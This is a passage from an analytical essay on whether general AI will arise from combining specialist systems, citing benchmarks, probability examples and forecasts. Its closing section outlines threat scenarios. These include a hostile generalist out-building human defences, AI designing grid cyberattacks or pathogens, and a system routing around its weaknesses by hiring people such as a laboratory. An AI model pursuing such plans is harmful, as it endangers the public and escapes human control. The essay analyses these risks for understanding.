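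The scores are old, as the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect mostly ordinary research and engineering to close the remaining gaps. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These are one person's estimates. A system could also reach 95% with only five out of ten points for storing memories.

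A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, comes closer to measuring faculties in combination. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its games require a player to cope with novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) put the best of the leading models at about 0.5%. By September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the foundation's standard conditions. A jump like this might occur when the last weak faculty improves, but we can't tell from the scores alone which faculties improved.

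Bakshi, a lawyer, is more pessimistic in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). He proposes 23 separate requirements for general intelligence, such as connecting symbols to the things they stand for. He argues that progress on one doesn't carry over to the others, so neither a single advance in design nor bigger models can produce AGI. If he is right about the requirements, developers will need several advances, which would make general intelligence harder to build but not impossible.

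### Putting specialists together

A system that is weak at something can pass the work to a part or tool that is good at it. Language models already do this when they use a calculator or search the web. GPT-5's "Auto" mode, which Hendrycks and colleagues used, similarly switches between answering immediately and reasoning at length, depending on the question.

Hoel and Kelly doubt that this can go very far, because they think integration has large drawbacks. How large they are depends on the task. Suppose a system contains ten specialists, each of which solves 95% of problems in its own field and 20% of other problems. If the system picks the right specialist nine times in ten, it solves 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5% of the problems, which is more than a generalist that solves 80% of everything. The system stays ahead as long as it picks the right specialist more than 80% of the time.

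Integration causes more failures when a single problem needs several specialists. Suppose a project has five steps, each done by a different specialist who succeeds 95% of the time, and each of the four handovers between them goes well 90% of the time. The project's chance of success is 0.95⁵ × 0.9⁴, or 51%. A generalist that needs no handovers and succeeds at each step only 90% of the time would finish 59% of such projects. To beat it, the specialists would need about 94% of their handovers to go well.

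Better communication could therefore matter more than better specialists. This supports Kaura's view that an artificial system could improve on human organisations by connecting its parts better. But nobody has shown that handovers stay efficient as the number of parts grows.

Dividing the work can also help when faculties conflict. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists and says that cognitive abilities can be in tension. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing rapidly, but this makes them worse at some other things. One person can't have a child's mind and an adult's at the same time, but an artificial system might run one copy that learns quickly and another that stays stable. It would then have to transfer what the first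 copy learned to the second.

Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". One example is giving a model all of a project's documents at once because it doesn't retain them from one day to the next. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't work well for projects that build up weeks of information. Web search likewise makes up for a model's unreliable recall of facts, but it can't find what a client said last Tuesday unless somebody wrote it down. The researchers suggest that a component that continually adjusts the model's weights might provide real long-term memory.

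A workaround can hide a weakness, but that doesn't mean tools should never count. Kelly observes that machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. A person who could summon a crane or a racing car whenever she liked would beat her neighbours at both lifting and speed, even though neither machine was part of her body.

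Whether a system of parts is one general mind depends partly on what we want to know. To judge what it can do, we should treat it as one system and let the people we compare it with use notebooks and calculators. It is more useful to ask how the system handles tasks its builders didn't anticipate than to ask where the mind ends. A system that can only send familiar problems to fixed destinations is more like a telephone switchboard, but working out which tools an unfamiliar problem needs and combining their results is itself a general ability.

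### Have specialists replaced generalists?

In the version of his essay that Kaura quotes, Hoel wrote that specialists would outcompete any broad general intelligence and were already doing so: "It's the generalists who are being replaced." In AI, mostly the opposite has happened since. Alexander recalls that many researchers expected progress in language to come from linguists building their knowledge into programs, but OpenAI succeeded by training a very large network on a lot of text. The resulting models can also write code and solve math problems.

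Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI models' benchmark scores rose across language, reasoning, coding and mathematics in 2025. This is indirect evidence against Hoel's forecast, because rising scores don't show how general models would do against the best specialised program in each field. The report also notes doubts about the reliability of benchmarks.

Specialized systems still have clear advantages in some fields. A dedicated chess program is much better at chess than a language model, and a pocket calculator multiplies using far less energy. AlphaFold has a similar advantage in predicting protein structures. A company that only needs to filter spam may spend less on a small program than on a general model.

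But specialists can win all these contests without replacing the generalist. A language model that can run a chess program gains nearly all the program's skill at chess and keeps its other abilities. Kaura expected something like this, arguing that specialists would stop competing effectively once a generalist could use their results better than people can. Hoel was right that specialists would remain useful, but he expected them to compete with the generalist, which can also use them as tools.

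Kaura adds that we couldn't rely on building specialists to defeat a hostile generalist. We might not know which specialists we needed, and the generalist might be better at building them than we are. This argument depends on the generalist already being well ahead of us and having the resources to build specialists, so we can infer little from it about how such a contest would go earlier.

### Exceeding people unevenly

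Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of savant systems, which far exceed people in some areas and fall well below them in others. Such a system might never go through a human-like stage, so anyone who waits for an AI that is human-like in every respect before worrying about superintelligence could wait too long.

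They also warn against judging a system by a single strange mistake. An image program might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions that a machine wouldn't. The mistake shows that the program has a weakness, but doesn't by itself show how capable it is at other tasks. Similarly, an excellent score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine can do everything that people with that score can do.

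They think a superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually every intellectual task is much less likely than a system with uneven abilities. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. This is plausible, but a different architecture only gives us reason to expect different weaknesses, and we can't infer from it how many there will be or how much they will matter. Astral Codex Ten notes that people aren't better than chimps in every way, but we are better in enough ways that nobody is in much doubt about the overall comparison.

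Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that any overall score is arbitrary is strongest when two minds are close. Suppose a machine beats people by 10 points on 95 tasks and loses by 30 points on the other five. People would score higher overall only if those five tasks carried more than a quarter of the total weight. Someone might defend that weighting if the five included raising children and keeping promises, but it would be hard to justify for most other sets of five.

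A system could also be dangerous without being ahead of us on most tasks. Kaura argues that even a fairly short list of problems that are easy for an AI but too hard for us would be worrying. Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI that can design and carry out cyberattacks on power grids, or engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, might arrive before AGI.

The calculation with five faculties counts somewhat against this. A harmful plan may need many steps, and a system that is hopeless at one of them will fail however good it is at the others. But it could choose a plan that avoids its weakness, or pay somebody to do the part it can't, such as hiring a laboratory if it can't pick up a test tube.
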